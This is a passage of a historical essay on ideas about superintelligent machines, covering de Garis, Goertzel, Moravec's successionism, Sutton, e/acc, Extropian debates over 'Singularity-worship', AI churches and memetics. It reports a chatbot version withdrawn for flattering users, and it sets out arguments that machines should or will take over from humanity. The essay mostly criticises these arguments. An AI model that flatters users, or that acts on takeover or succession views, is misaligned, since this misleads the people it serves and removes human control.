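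De Garis based his estimate of the artilect's powers on processing speed. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on each atom might hold 10²⁴ bits and switch each of them 10¹⁵ times a second. The product is 10³⁹, which de Garis gives as roughly 10⁴⁰. A computer the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. He wrote that this "proves" artilects will have godlike minds. But he also wrote that the supercomputers of the day were close to the brain's speed and still far from intelligent, so speed alone cannot be enough for intelligence.

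He gave the Cosmists six arguments. Three of them, based on human curiosity, economic momentum and military rivalry, are reasons to expect people to build artilects rather than reasons to want them. The others are mostly about awe. Human lives are short and the universe is enormous, so Cosmists want to create something that can explore and understand all of it. They also have religious feelings that traditional religions no longer satisfy, and building gods would give them a "scientist's religion". The Cosmists see a superior mind as a higher form of being, and believe humanity's purpose is to produce it.

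The Terrans reply that artilects might regard people as pests. Engineers will probably have to evolve such complicated machines rather than design them, so nobody will be able to predict how they behave. The Terrans also call the Cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who want no part in the project. Because the Terrans could not win once artilects existed, they would have to attack early, and the Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. De Garis predicted a war late in this century with billions of dead. He got that figure by extending a line through the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, and those are too few points to support a forecast.

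At his talks, de Garis asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe humanity out. Usually between 40 and 60 percent said yes. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a fair sample of the public, but it is still striking that about half of them accepted the risk. De Garis was divided himself, and said in *The Coming Artilect War* (2012) that he was a Cosmist in private but had mixed feelings in public.

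There is little sign that he took anything from the Russians. He derived "Cosmist" directly from "cosmos", and his 2008 paper cites only his own book. The Extropians knew his labels as early as August 1997, when Finney, in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the list about de Garis's interview with Wired and compared de Garis's forecast with Hans Moravec's.

### Goertzel's manifesto

*A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) used the word for something gentler, a "practical philosophy" of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe. Its main values are joy, growth and choice, and Goertzel hoped to see minds far beyond human ones because they could have more of all three. Once machines had made work unnecessary, he expected minds to spend most of their time on art, meaning the making of patterns for other minds to appreciate, which for him included science.

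Goertzel devoted a chapter to whether Cosmism advocates human extinction. He said it does not, because forcing people out of existence would violate the value of choice. Anyone who wanted to remain an ordinary human could, provided they did not hold others back. But he also imagined a choice between a static, fascist world of humans and a joyful, free world without any, and said a Cosmist would obviously choose the second. He thought such a choice was extremely unlikely ever to arise.

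Someone had asked him whether he would stop working on AI if he knew it would directly harm a huge number of people. He replied with the slogan "Obsolete the dilemma!", meaning that a path leading to mass destruction was probably a bad one and that a better one could be found. That is often sensible advice, but it assumes that developers will see the danger in time and be free to change course. Both assumptions are doubtful because, as he had written a few pages earlier, many groups were developing powerful technology without coordination, some of them for military use. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee human welfare after the Singularity.

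Goertzel acknowledged that he owed little to earlier Cosmists. He chose the name for lack of a better one, said he was "largely ignoring" the details of previous uses, and relied on Wikipedia for both Tsiolkovsky and de Garis. His short history omits Fedorov and dates the Russian Cosmists to the mid-1800s, although Tsiolkovsky was born in 1857 and Fedorov did most of his writing after 1870. The idea closest to Fedorov's, that people will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future", appears in a list of ten convictions that Goertzel adapted from Giulio Prisco, the futurist behind the Turing Church. Goertzel did have a personal link to Soviet science through the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, to whom he dedicated the book, but he says they never explicitly discussed Cosmism.

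### Moravec's argument

De Garis's Cosmists wanted to build something greater than themselves, whether or not it had anything to do with them. Moravec, by contrast, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent robots would be humanity's descendants, and he summarised the book in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989).

Moravec expected such machines fairly soon. The retina was the best understood part of the nervous system, and he estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match it. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by a figure in between, 10,000, to get ten trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he predicted that a personal computer would reach that speed in about forty years, around 2029.

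Moravec's argument that these machines would be descendants has several premises. The first is that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material they run in does not matter. The body replaces its atoms throughout life, yet the person survives. His story of the robot surgeon applies the same idea to the whole brain.

Next, Moravec argued that people inherit much more than genes. Language, skills and knowledge pass from mind to mind, and a growing share of them is stored in libraries and computers. In *Mind Children*, he predicted that machines would eventually maintain and improve themselves without human help. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next.

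Moravec also thought that descendants need not resemble their parents. Engineers might design better humans, but these would still be made of protein, and he called them a "second-rate kind of robot" that only "human chauvinists" would prefer. He expected the machines to learn what they knew from people and to adopt many of their goals, and concluded that being replaced by them would be a form of inheritance. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for Wired, quotes him as saying that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

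The conclusion does not follow from the first premise. If a person is a pattern, an exact copy of the pattern may be the same person, which is an argument for uploading. A robot built from scratch doesn't contain anybody's pattern. It may know human languages and science, but a hostile foreign power might know them too, so this knowledge isn't enough to make the robot humanity's heir.

Moravec was not satisfied with having heirs. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, written in the mid-1980s, he called it an "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area, and he offered mind transfer as a way to keep up. He gave the same reason in *After Life*, where he wrote that it would be disappointing to live for a very long time and be "grandly upstaged" by his own creations. In his view, even uploading would not preserve individuals for long. People would swap and merge memories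 until they mostly remembered other people's experiences, and eventually all the life of the solar system would combine into one "supercivilization".

### Whose values would the heirs have?

Moravec's account of how the machines would take over makes the claim about shared values harder to believe. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), robots first do all the work while humanity enjoys a long retirement funded by taxes on automated companies. Only humans can vote. Human lawmakers build the law into each company's motives, so that a well-made company would be "happy to die" rather than break it.

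Moravec told Platt that humans might lose control of their machines in space if a company went bankrupt and left its research robots there unsupervised. The robots would become "superintelligent wildlife", compete for matter and energy, and evolve rapidly. Before long they would want the Earth as well. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

So the machines that inherit the Earth in this story are the descendants of abandoned machines, not the ones people carefully brought up. Many rounds of competition have rewarded whatever helped them expand. Moravec replied that they would still be interested in their origins, as people are in the origin of life, and would probably recreate humans in simulation. He thought they were more likely than biological children to resurrect people. This oddly echoes Fedorov, though he made resurrection a duty and Moravec's robots would do it out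 of curiosity.

Moravec kept the claim about values in his next book, *Robot*. Blackwell's synopsis quotes him as saying the machines will "share our goals and values". He may have thought that intelligence and competition lead any mind to roughly the values people already have. If so, his case depends much more on that assumption than on the comparison with children.

### Consciousness and consent

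The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990. He objected to the assumption that all thinking is computation, which seemed to imply that faster computers must one day supersede humanity. A post to the newsgroup sci.nanotech that January described the possibility that horrified him, in which AI succeeds and everyone uploads, but the machines turn out not to be conscious and nobody is left to notice the mistake.

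Moravec answered that a robot could claim to be conscious and behave as if it were, and that nobody could then prove it wasn't. This reply is weak because he also expected engineers to program robots to talk and act this way. His better argument is gradual replacement. If a surgeon replaces one neuron at a time with a part that does the same job, and the patient notices nothing, it is hard to name the moment when consciousness stops. But the argument applies only to machines that copy a brain closely, and the robots he expected to take over would not be copies. *Pattern Identity*, an essay on an anarchist website, adds that the theory gives no evidence that anyone could carry out such a transfer.

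Platt asked Moravec about people who did not want this kind of progress. Moravec first said that they would "get used to it", then argued that nobody would be forced, because the change would come through the market. People would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious, and they could refuse at each step. But buying a robot to clean the bathroom is not agreeing to human extinction, and people who refused to buy one would face the same outcome. Moravec also compared himself to a mosquito pushing a rolling boulder. If the process really is unstoppable, asking for consent is pointless, but it also makes no sense to praise the result as something people chose.

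The comparison with children is also flawed because children usually take over when their parents grow old and die anyway, whereas Moravec's robots would displace people who might have lived much longer, along with their human children. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. That is unfair to Moravec, who wished nobody harm, but he did describe the end of humanity cheerfully.

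### Successionism today

Moravec's direct influence is easiest to see in Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton quoted Moravec and told his audience not to resist succession by machines. In 2025 he argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable because no single authority controls humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

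The argument depends heavily on the first step, since governments that agreed on a limit could interrupt the second and third. It shows at most that succession will happen, which leaves open whether people should welcome it. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as something alien. He wanted people to give them good values, much as parents try to do.

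Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began online in 2022, was blunter. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes an early website for the movement, which promised to preserve "the light of technocapital" and declared: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Moravec had wanted his robots to remember humans as their parents. Many people who later adopted the e/acc label only wanted fewer rules for AI companies, so the label doesn't reliably show who would accept human extinction. According to the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known accelerationists, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did.

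The phrase "worthy successor" appeared in Moravec's 1994 paper. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company, has made it the name of a discussion about which machines would deserve to take over. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future. He held a symposium on worthy successors in San Francisco in June 2025. Faggella does not want companies to rush, and he supports international governance of AI partly because he fears a race would produce an unworthy successor.

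The view has also reached people with the money to act on it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls a party argument in which Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. Musk has since said that Page's attitude was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI.

### What AI safety rejected and what it kept

In 2010 the two camps were not yet clearly separate. Goertzel mentioned in his manifesto that he was a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, which later became one of the best-known organisations warning against superintelligence. Yudkowsky had also changed his mind. When he made his 1996 remark about being "ground up for spare atoms", he cared more about creating superintelligence than about what happened to people.

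In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagined a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. Moravec had suggested that uploaded people would turn down their own boredom almost immediately so they could think for longer. A small reduction might do no harm, but Yudkowsky's example shows that the value of the future can depend heavily on a motive that seems like a nuisance.

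Nick Bostrom made Penrose's worry part of the case for AI safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a possible civilisation with astonishing technology but nobody conscious to enjoy it, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. By 2023 safety researchers were treating successionists as a danger in their own right. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has a chapter on malicious use that discusses people who want AI to displace humanity.

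Robin Hanson defends the successor view by arguing that future humans will also have values that people today would dislike, so it is inconsistent to fear strange machines and accept strange great-grandchildren. This is a good argument against demanding that values never change. It is less persuasive about how far they might change, because great-grandchildren will still have human brains and parents, while an AI could have almost any motives and come to power within a few years.

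Some of the researchers most worried about AI accept part of Moravec's case, in that they don't object to a successor merely because it is made of silicon. In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, distinguished whether an AI does what its makers want from whether it would be a good successor. He thought an AI might be a good successor even if it didn't do what its makers wanted, and that too few people were studying the second question. Nate Soares wrote in 2023 that he would be happy to share the universe with very strange minds, but that an AI would not care about anyone else's flourishing unless its makers managed to build that in.

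Critics have used this common ground to argue that the two camps want the same thing. According to RNS, the philosopher Émile Torres expects any attempt to realise these visions to cause human extinction, and regards even transhumanists like Yudkowsky as pro-extinction. Brennan replied that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death" people they have met. Brennan and Torres disagree partly over Moravec's first premise. Brennan thinks an upload with their memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan, and Torres does not.

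## The deity view: Powers, Omega Points and churches

Moravec compared intelligent machines to children, which left people at least as much influence as parents have over how their children turn out. Other writers compared superintelligent machines to gods. Most of the Extropians who did so were not religious and used the word mainly to say how far above people such a mind would be. But believers also trust a god and wait for it to save them, and by 1996 some members of the Extropians list thought their friends had begun to treat superintelligence the same way.

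### Vinge's Powers

The list usually called superintelligences "Powers", a word it took from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, the laws of physics allow cleverer minds farther from the centre of the galaxy. The Powers live in the outermost region and are so advanced that everyone else regards them as gods. Merchants do business with them, and the scholars who study them call their subject applied theology. The work is dangerous because one Power, the Blight, destroys other Powers and takes over whole civilisations.

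Vinge's Powers have histories and rivals, and they can die, so they are gods only by comparison with the people below them. He made a similar comparison in his 1993 paper, writing that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He ended the paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed "beyond the scale of our comprehension". Anyone who expects superintelligence expects a god by that definition, which does not require the god to be good.

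### Teilhard, Tipler and the end of time

Decades earlier, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, had put a god at the end of evolution. His superiors would not let him publish *The Phenomenon of Man*, which came out in 1955, after his death. In it he argued that evolution tends towards greater complexity and consciousness. He believed human minds were already forming a layer of thought around the planet, and he expected them to converge in a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

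Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, borrowed the name "Omega Point" and tried to give the idea a basis in physics in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse. He argued that if life has spread everywhere by then, it can steer the collapse so that space shrinks at different rates in different directions, and use the resulting temperature differences as a source of energy. This energy supply grows without limit as the end approaches, so computers can run faster and faster.

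Suppose the minds' speed doubles whenever the time remaining halves. Between one minute and half a minute before the end, they complete some number of steps. In the next quarter of a minute they run twice as fast for half as long, so they complete the same number again. This repeats without limit, so the minds have infinitely many thoughts even though the universe ends after a finite time. Tipler called the limit of this process the Omega Point and argued that it was God. It would have enough computing power to simulate everyone who had ever lived, which he considered the resurrection of the dead.

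The arithmetic works, but few physicists accepted the rest. The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing the book for Nature, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse unlikely. Tipler answered that future life would find a way to reverse the acceleration. He had also predicted that the Higgs boson would have a mass of about 220 GeV, but in 2012 physicists at CERN found the particle with a mass of 125 GeV.

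In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), published before the astronomers' discovery, the physicist David Deutsch took the infinite computation seriously but rejected the theology. He argued that a mind that becomes immensely powerful near the end of time did not create the universe and cannot answer prayers today, an objection that would hold even if Tipler had been right about the collapse.

### The "Singularity-worship" quarrel

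The Extropians' own quarrel over religion started in late November 1996 with a discussion of what it would cost to revive a frozen body. Yudkowsky, who was 17, answered "Zero", explaining that revival would come after the Singularity, when everything would be effectively free.

On 2 December Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, complained on the list of "singularity-worship". He thought the Singularity had no more real support than the claim that the dictatorship of the proletariat was inevitable, and he asked to see a well-researched paper if one existed. Repairing frozen cells would be hard, but people could at least estimate what it required, while nobody could do that for a Singularity.

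Others agreed with him. Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity", and pointed out that members could not agree on what it was, when it would happen or whether it would be good. James Rogers called it "an easy way out" and recommended acting as though it would never happen. E. Shaun Russell noticed that the word fitted the doomsayers' slogan "The ___ is near!", and Kurzweil later titled a book *The Singularity Is Near*.

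The list had given outsiders some reason to suspect that Extropians were a cult. In August, in a discussion where More said he found that accusation frustrating, a member had told people who wanted to keep their human limitations that these would "cost you your existence". Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid the label. Two days before Sandberg's complaint, in a discussion of publicity, he had advised against mentioning Extropians unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

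During the quarrel, somebody warned that the idea of a Singularity could easily lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Eight months later, Yudkowsky (1997), in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, attributed the sentence to Sandberg, adding "I believe". He seems to have misremembered, because the sentence is not in Sandberg's post, and the quotation marks in Yudkowsky's original reply show that the person who wrote it was answering Sandberg.

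The reply challenges "my good Lyle and More" to say what they had done for the future. Lyle was Lyle Burkhead, who had complained in *THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY! THIS IS ...* (1996) about finding himself "among believers who want to propagate their meme". But he posted that complaint more than six hours before Sandberg's message, and More is the likelier author of the disputed passage. The passage calls for "critical thinking, creativity, and hard work", and a message from the following day quotes Finney agreeing with "Max's general point" and suggesting that the Extropian Principles should say something about critical thinking. The passage also repeats More's long-standing complaint that religion teaches people to wait.

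### Reasoning from unequal minds

Yudkowsky was offended, and he answered at length. He called himself an "Algernon", after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, and believed his brain had unusual strengths and matching weaknesses. So he claimed to know what it was like both to outclass another mind and to be outclassed. After years of reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he was still finding things he had missed. He had also spent days struggling with a program while taking Prozac, which he blamed for switching off his creativity. After he stopped taking it, he fixed the program in about fifteen minutes.

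He asked the list to imagine that difference "magnified a few hundred times". He wrote that his beliefs came from this experience and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He concluded that there would be a Singularity if technology held out.

The charge of passivity puzzled him. He divided problems into those people had to solve before the Singularity, such as enhancing intelligence and building AI, and those they could leave to the Powers, such as reviving people who had been frozen. He wanted people to create smarter minds as soon as possible and let those minds handle everything else, and he asked, "How do we get from there to inactivity?"

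Damien Sullivan, who signed himself "Twirlip of Greymist" after a character in Vinge's novel, found a good objection in Yudkowsky's favourite book, where Hofstadter describes two programming languages he invented, BlooP and FlooP. A BlooP program must fix in advance how many times it will repeat a step, whereas a FlooP program can go on indefinitely, so FlooP can compute things that BlooP can't. As far as anyone knows, the obvious next step, a more powerful language called GlooP, doesn't exist, because FlooP can already compute everything that any computer can.

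Sullivan suggested that human understanding might be like FlooP. In Sullivan's view, Yudkowsky had seen a gap between himself and Hofstadter and assumed that there were more gaps above it, when the next level might be the last. If so, Powers could invent things that people never would, but people could understand those inventions afterwards.

Yudkowsky replied that the Powers might think in basic concepts that a human brain could only simulate "through billions of years of labor". Sullivan treated this as a concession. It was one in principle, but in practice it helps Yudkowsky, since people who need a billion years to follow a plan can't do much about it. Neither of them could show which kind of mind was possible. Yudkowsky's experience was evidence that some people think better than others, which nobody had denied, but it didn't show that anyone could build a mind hundreds of times better.

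### Who was right about passivity?

List members soon gave evidence on both sides. Peter McCluskey found the Singularity one of the strongest motives he knew, because a sudden change would let one person decide whether the future was friendly or hostile. Sandberg guessed that 95 percent of people would react the other way, because they would be frightened by the thought that individuals can change the entire future. McCluskey also admitted that the idea made him more complacent about cryonics research. Eugene Leitl answered, "See? The harm's done, already", and asked where McCluskey would find a decent way to be frozen when he was on his deathbed.

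The best evidence came from Yudkowsky himself in August 1997. A professor who was breeding or raising more efficient chickens had liked one of his essays, but said he might retire because the future would make all his work obsolete. Yudkowsky pointed out that chickens feed people who might help bring about the Singularity, and the professor decided to carry on. Yudkowsky told the list that he could express his feelings about the conversation only with several lines of question marks, and admitted that Sandberg seemed to have been right.

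Rick Knight had felt the same apathy, and he explained that every time he tried to imagine life after the Singularity, somebody told him his imagination was too small. Yudkowsky did sometimes argue this way. In *SI* (1996), he had answered one member's picture of an irritable superintelligence by quoting a clergyman who gave the dimensions of heaven, including the thickness of its walls. The joke is fair, because the clergyman's heaven is only a very large city, but people who aren't allowed to picture a future have little reason to work for it.

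Sandberg suggested telling people that their individual choices could make different kinds of Singularity more or less likely. In one, a small elite would leave everyone else behind. Another was a "Borg-de Chardin singularity where we all become one", named after the *Star Trek* villains and Teilhard. He also imagined a sudden profusion of new kinds of beings, and a future in which nobody tried to control events.

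More and Sandberg were right that the idea can make people passive, and that its resemblance to religious hope is a reason to check one's reasoning carefully. But the resemblance doesn't show that the prediction is false, and Forste's joke about the Rapture doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky was right that expecting minds that humans can't predict doesn't require believing in anything supernatural.

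His worst mistake was wanting to postpone the questions of whether the Singularity would be a good thing and whether the Powers would be ethical. He wrote that the answers people needed for the time being were "Almost certainly" and "of course". Whether the Powers would be ethical was the most important problem, and it shouldn't have been postponed, because people can't leave it to unethical Powers to correct themselves.

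Hara Ra, another member, remarked of a later exchange on the Powers' ethics that when he substituted "God" for "Powers", "this thread becomes theology". The critics could sound religious too. A few weeks before the quarrel, Burkhead had written that the Singularity would come only through someone who knew the idea had its roots in the Bible. In 1999 John Clark reminded Burkhead that he had also told people they might never have to die if they hung on for a few decades and joined "the right group".

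### An atheist's creed

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) is very like a creed, although Yudkowsky was an atheist and insisted that the Principles "surely are not articles of faith". Four of them define a Singularitarian, and the rest describe what most Singularitarians think.

The creed is mainly about action. An earlier definition of "Singularitarian" had covered anyone who argued that technology would cause a Singularity. Yudkowsky restricted the word to people who work to bring one about, which answers More's complaint, since belief alone is no longer enough. On his rough scale, helping when a chance happens to come along is worth 25 percent, looking for chances 50 percent, and making plans to create them 80 percent.

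Singularitarians must also be willing to share everyone else's fate. "You can be in it for the godhood", he wrote, as long as you think godhood is available to everyone. Someone who expects the Singularity to exterminate humanity must expect to die too. This rule excludes people like den Otter, who wanted to upload before anyone else and win everything.

In return, the Principles offer hope and a clear conscience. The hope is endless growth for every human being, which Yudkowsky called Apotheosis, Greek for becoming a god. He noted that 150,000 people die every day, and wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He said this was not a promise. Many religions have offered similar comfort, and Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, treats transhumanism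 as a modern form of hopes once expressed through religion.

Yudkowsky built in several protections against worship. Members must see the Singularity as a natural event that people cause with technology, "something really cool that happens when we press a button". They may privately believe that it will trigger Armageddon, but they should mention this at most once and keep it out of the engineering. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, Vinge and the Singularity Institute, has authority over other members. A Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died. Yudkowsky also asked members to keep their sense of humour and to let "That's stupid" overrule any ideology, including his own.

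These rules are sensible protection against gurus and rituals, but they protect less against deference to the machine, because another principle is to accept the "sovereignty of intelligence". Yudkowsky reasoned that earlier minds would have got the deepest questions wrong, so people today probably do too, and a greater intelligence may know better. He wrote that if superintelligences decided to break people up for their atoms, perhaps they would be right, and people wise enough to understand the reasons would agree. A believer who submits to God's will for reasons beyond human understanding thinks in much the same way. By the 2001 revision, he was less sure that the superintelligence would be kind and said the invention of Friendly AI had complicated matters.

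Max More disliked the idea of a supreme mind. In 1999 he told the list that omnipotence was "a fantasy to be reserved for religions", and that even an extremely powerful being would gain from cooperating with others. Sandberg complained the same year that people had turned the Singularity into an omnipotent collective mind "lurking beyond 2020".

### Groups that welcomed the comparison

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded on 3 March 2006, had no objection to religious language. Its president, Lincoln Cannon, explained why in a talk to transhumanists in the virtual world Second Life, published as *Revisiting Transfigurism* (2008). He and his friends already believed that their faith required them to use technology to make people immortal, and they had nearly set up a Foundation for Immortality and Resurrection Science and Technology when they discovered transhumanism.

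Mormon theology makes this easier than most theologies do. In Cannon's account, God did not create the world from nothing and is not all-powerful. He emerged among other spirits, was more intelligent than they were, and set up laws to help them advance until they could become gods themselves. This makes him rather like a benevolent Power. Cannon compared the Singularity with the millennium, when Mormons expect mortals to become immortal "in the twinkling of an eye". He also compared the creation of new worlds by gods with Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation.

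Cannon thought transhumanists denied being a quasi-religious cult too sternly, and he found this "revealing". He answered the charge of passivity by saying that his tradition teaches that faith without works is dead, and that the association's members affirm a duty to prepare for the risks of new technology. His parallels show that a Mormon can become a transhumanist without giving up much, but they don't make Mormon or transhumanist expectations more likely to come true.

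Giulio Prisco, who had arranged the talk, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers in 2008. The Order called itself an "UNreligion" because its members did not think any god had made the universe, but hoped that intelligent life would eventually become godlike and fill it. Prisco later started the Turing Church, a loose online community, and set out its ideas in *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018). He hopes that future science will recover enough information about the past to bring back the dead. This resembles Fedorov's common task, but the method Prisco imagines may depend on physics nobody has discovered.

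Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then Uber, went further and proposed to worship a machine. Wired brought his church, Way of the Future, to public attention in 2017 when it reported on the church's legal papers. Its stated purpose was to develop and promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Levandowski told the magazine that if something was a billion times smarter than the smartest human, "what else are you going to call it?" He wanted the machine to regard people as its "beloved elders" and look after them, and thought it wise to start on good terms with it. He closed the church at the end of 2020, gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights fund, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

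Levandowski's plan assumes that a superintelligence would care how people had treated it. A human ruler probably would, but a machine might not have that motive unless somebody gave it one. If people can choose its motives, they would do better to make it benevolent than to flatter it. There is no clear evidence that Levandowski got the idea from the Extropians, and it is simple enough that he could have thought of it himself.

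More recent worship has had little to do with churches. In May 2025 Rolling Stone reported on people whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was God, or that it had chosen them for a sacred mission. That September Adele Lopez, writing on the forum LessWrong, described users who produced mystical texts about spirals and awakening with chatbots and then spread them. In January 2026 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, produced scriptures for a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. It is hard to tell how much of this their human owners had asked for, or whether any of it counts as worship.

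These chatbot gods are very different from Vinge's Powers, which are remote and think in ways nobody can follow. A chatbot answers at once, in plain language, and often tells its users that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it was too flattering. Sandberg and More had worried about people waiting for a distant machine to save them, but they seem not to have foreseen that people would worship a machine because they enjoyed talking to it.

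### The part AI safety kept

Yudkowsky and the researchers he influenced later dropped most of the religious attitude. They no longer trust a superior mind to be good merely because it is superior, and many of them expect disaster unless somebody prevents it. They also show less awe, because they want to know what a machine's goals are and how its makers could check them.

They kept Vinge's claim that people cannot predict what a much smarter mind will do, but Yudkowsky made it more precise. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagined watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a much weaker opponent. The spectator can confidently predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict his moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as he does.

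The prediction works because everyone knows what Kasparov is trying to do. If people don't know what a superintelligence is trying to do, they can predict only that it will probably succeed. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, at the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, published *Vingean Reflection*, a paper named after Vinge about an AI that builds a smarter successor and can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. The AI needs some general reason to trust the successor, and Fallenstein and Soares looked for one in mathematical logic.

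## Memetics and the Church of Virus

The Extropians already knew the word "meme" when Lyle Burkhead complained in 1996 about believers who wanted to "propagate their meme". That year's Principles named memetics as a study of spontaneous order, alongside evolution and brain function, and More put Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* among the first ten books he recommended. Memetics offered a way to explain why people believe things, whether or not those things are true. List members used it to explain religion and to plan publicity for the Singularity, and David McFadzean used it to design a church.

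### How a false idea can spread

Natural selection works on anything that copies itself, as long as the copies sometimes differ and the differences affect how often they are copied in turn. Memeticists thought ideas met these conditions. People pick up ideas from one another and change them a little as they repeat them, and the versions that are easiest to remember or most tempting to repeat become common. Being true often helps an idea spread, because people notice when advice fails. But an idea can also spread while harming the people who hold it, provided they pass it on before the harm stops them.

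Grant's *Memetics Lexicon* collected the enthusiasts' vocabulary in 1990. Memes that spread together form a "meme-complex". Its "bait" promises a benefit, its "hook" urges people to pass it on, and its "threat" discourages them from leaving or altering it. A "vaccime", such as faith or scepticism, protects people against rival ideas.

Anders Sandberg and two co-authors divided the spread of a meme into stages, much as a biologist describes the life cycle of a parasite. One person has to express the idea, and another has to notice, accept, remember and repeat it.

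Suppose a chain letter promises luck to anyone who copies it. Each copier sends it to 20 people, half of them read it, 18 percent of the readers take it seriously, and half of those copy it before they forget. Each copier then produces 0.9 new copiers (20 × 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.5), so if 1,000 people start the letter, only about five are copying it after fifty rounds. If someone adds a threat of bad luck for breaking the chain, and 22 percent of readers now take the letter seriously, each copier produces 1.1 new ones, and the same 1,000 people lead to about 117,000 copiers after fifty rounds. The new letter is no truer than the old one and probably makes its readers more anxious.

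Religions have more parts, which gives them more room to adapt. Christianity uses salvation as bait and damnation as a threat, but the core belief in God does not depend on the balance between them, so preachers can talk more about heaven and less about hell when audiences change.

This vocabulary also fits true ideas. Advice to wash your hands has a bait (health), a threat (disease) and a reason for parents to repeat it to their children, so finding a bait and a threat in an idea isn't evidence against it. Grant wrote that memetics was mostly concerned with how an idea spreads rather than whether it is true, but he still classed some ideas as diseases. His examples of people who no longer care about their own survival because of a meme include "any military personnel", a description most soldiers would dispute.

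He took that category, "memeoid", from Keith Henson, an engineer who had co-founded the L-5 Society. Henson had also argued that memes compete because a person can hold only so many of them, and that writing makes doctrines change more slowly. In 1985 he applied the theory to his friends in an article for the society's newsletter, "Memes, L5 and the Religion of the Space Colonies". Henson is the clearest link between the space enthusiasts of the 1970s and the memeticists of the 1990s.

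### Dawkins on religion as a virus

In *Viruses of the Mind*, Dawkins (1991) argued that an environment suits parasites made of information if it readily copies information accurately and obeys the instructions contained in it. Cells copy DNA and follow its instructions, so biological viruses can exploit them. Computers do the same with programs, and in 1988 the Internet Worm clogged about 6,000 computers within a day.

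Human brains are worse at both, but Dawkins thought they were good enough. Regional accents last for generations, so people must copy speech fairly accurately, and most children follow their parents' religion. Children have to absorb a language and much other knowledge quickly, which he argued makes it hard for them to keep out false or harmful information.

Dawkins then imagined a medical textbook's description of a patient infected with faith. The patient is certain of something without evidence and considers this certainty a virtue. He also thinks mysteries are better left unsolved. These beliefs protect each other, because someone who admires belief without evidence will not change his mind when told there is none. Dawkins added, more tentatively, that some doctrines might succeed because they are absurd. Believing that bread becomes a body is harder than believing that it symbolises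 one, so it is better proof of commitment.

He denied that science was also a virus. Scientific ideas spread from person to person too, but scientists select them for qualities such as testability and consistency. This distinction is reasonable for institutions but less useful for judging individuals, since most people who know that the Earth goes round the Sun learned it as children from adults they trusted, the same way others learned about hell.

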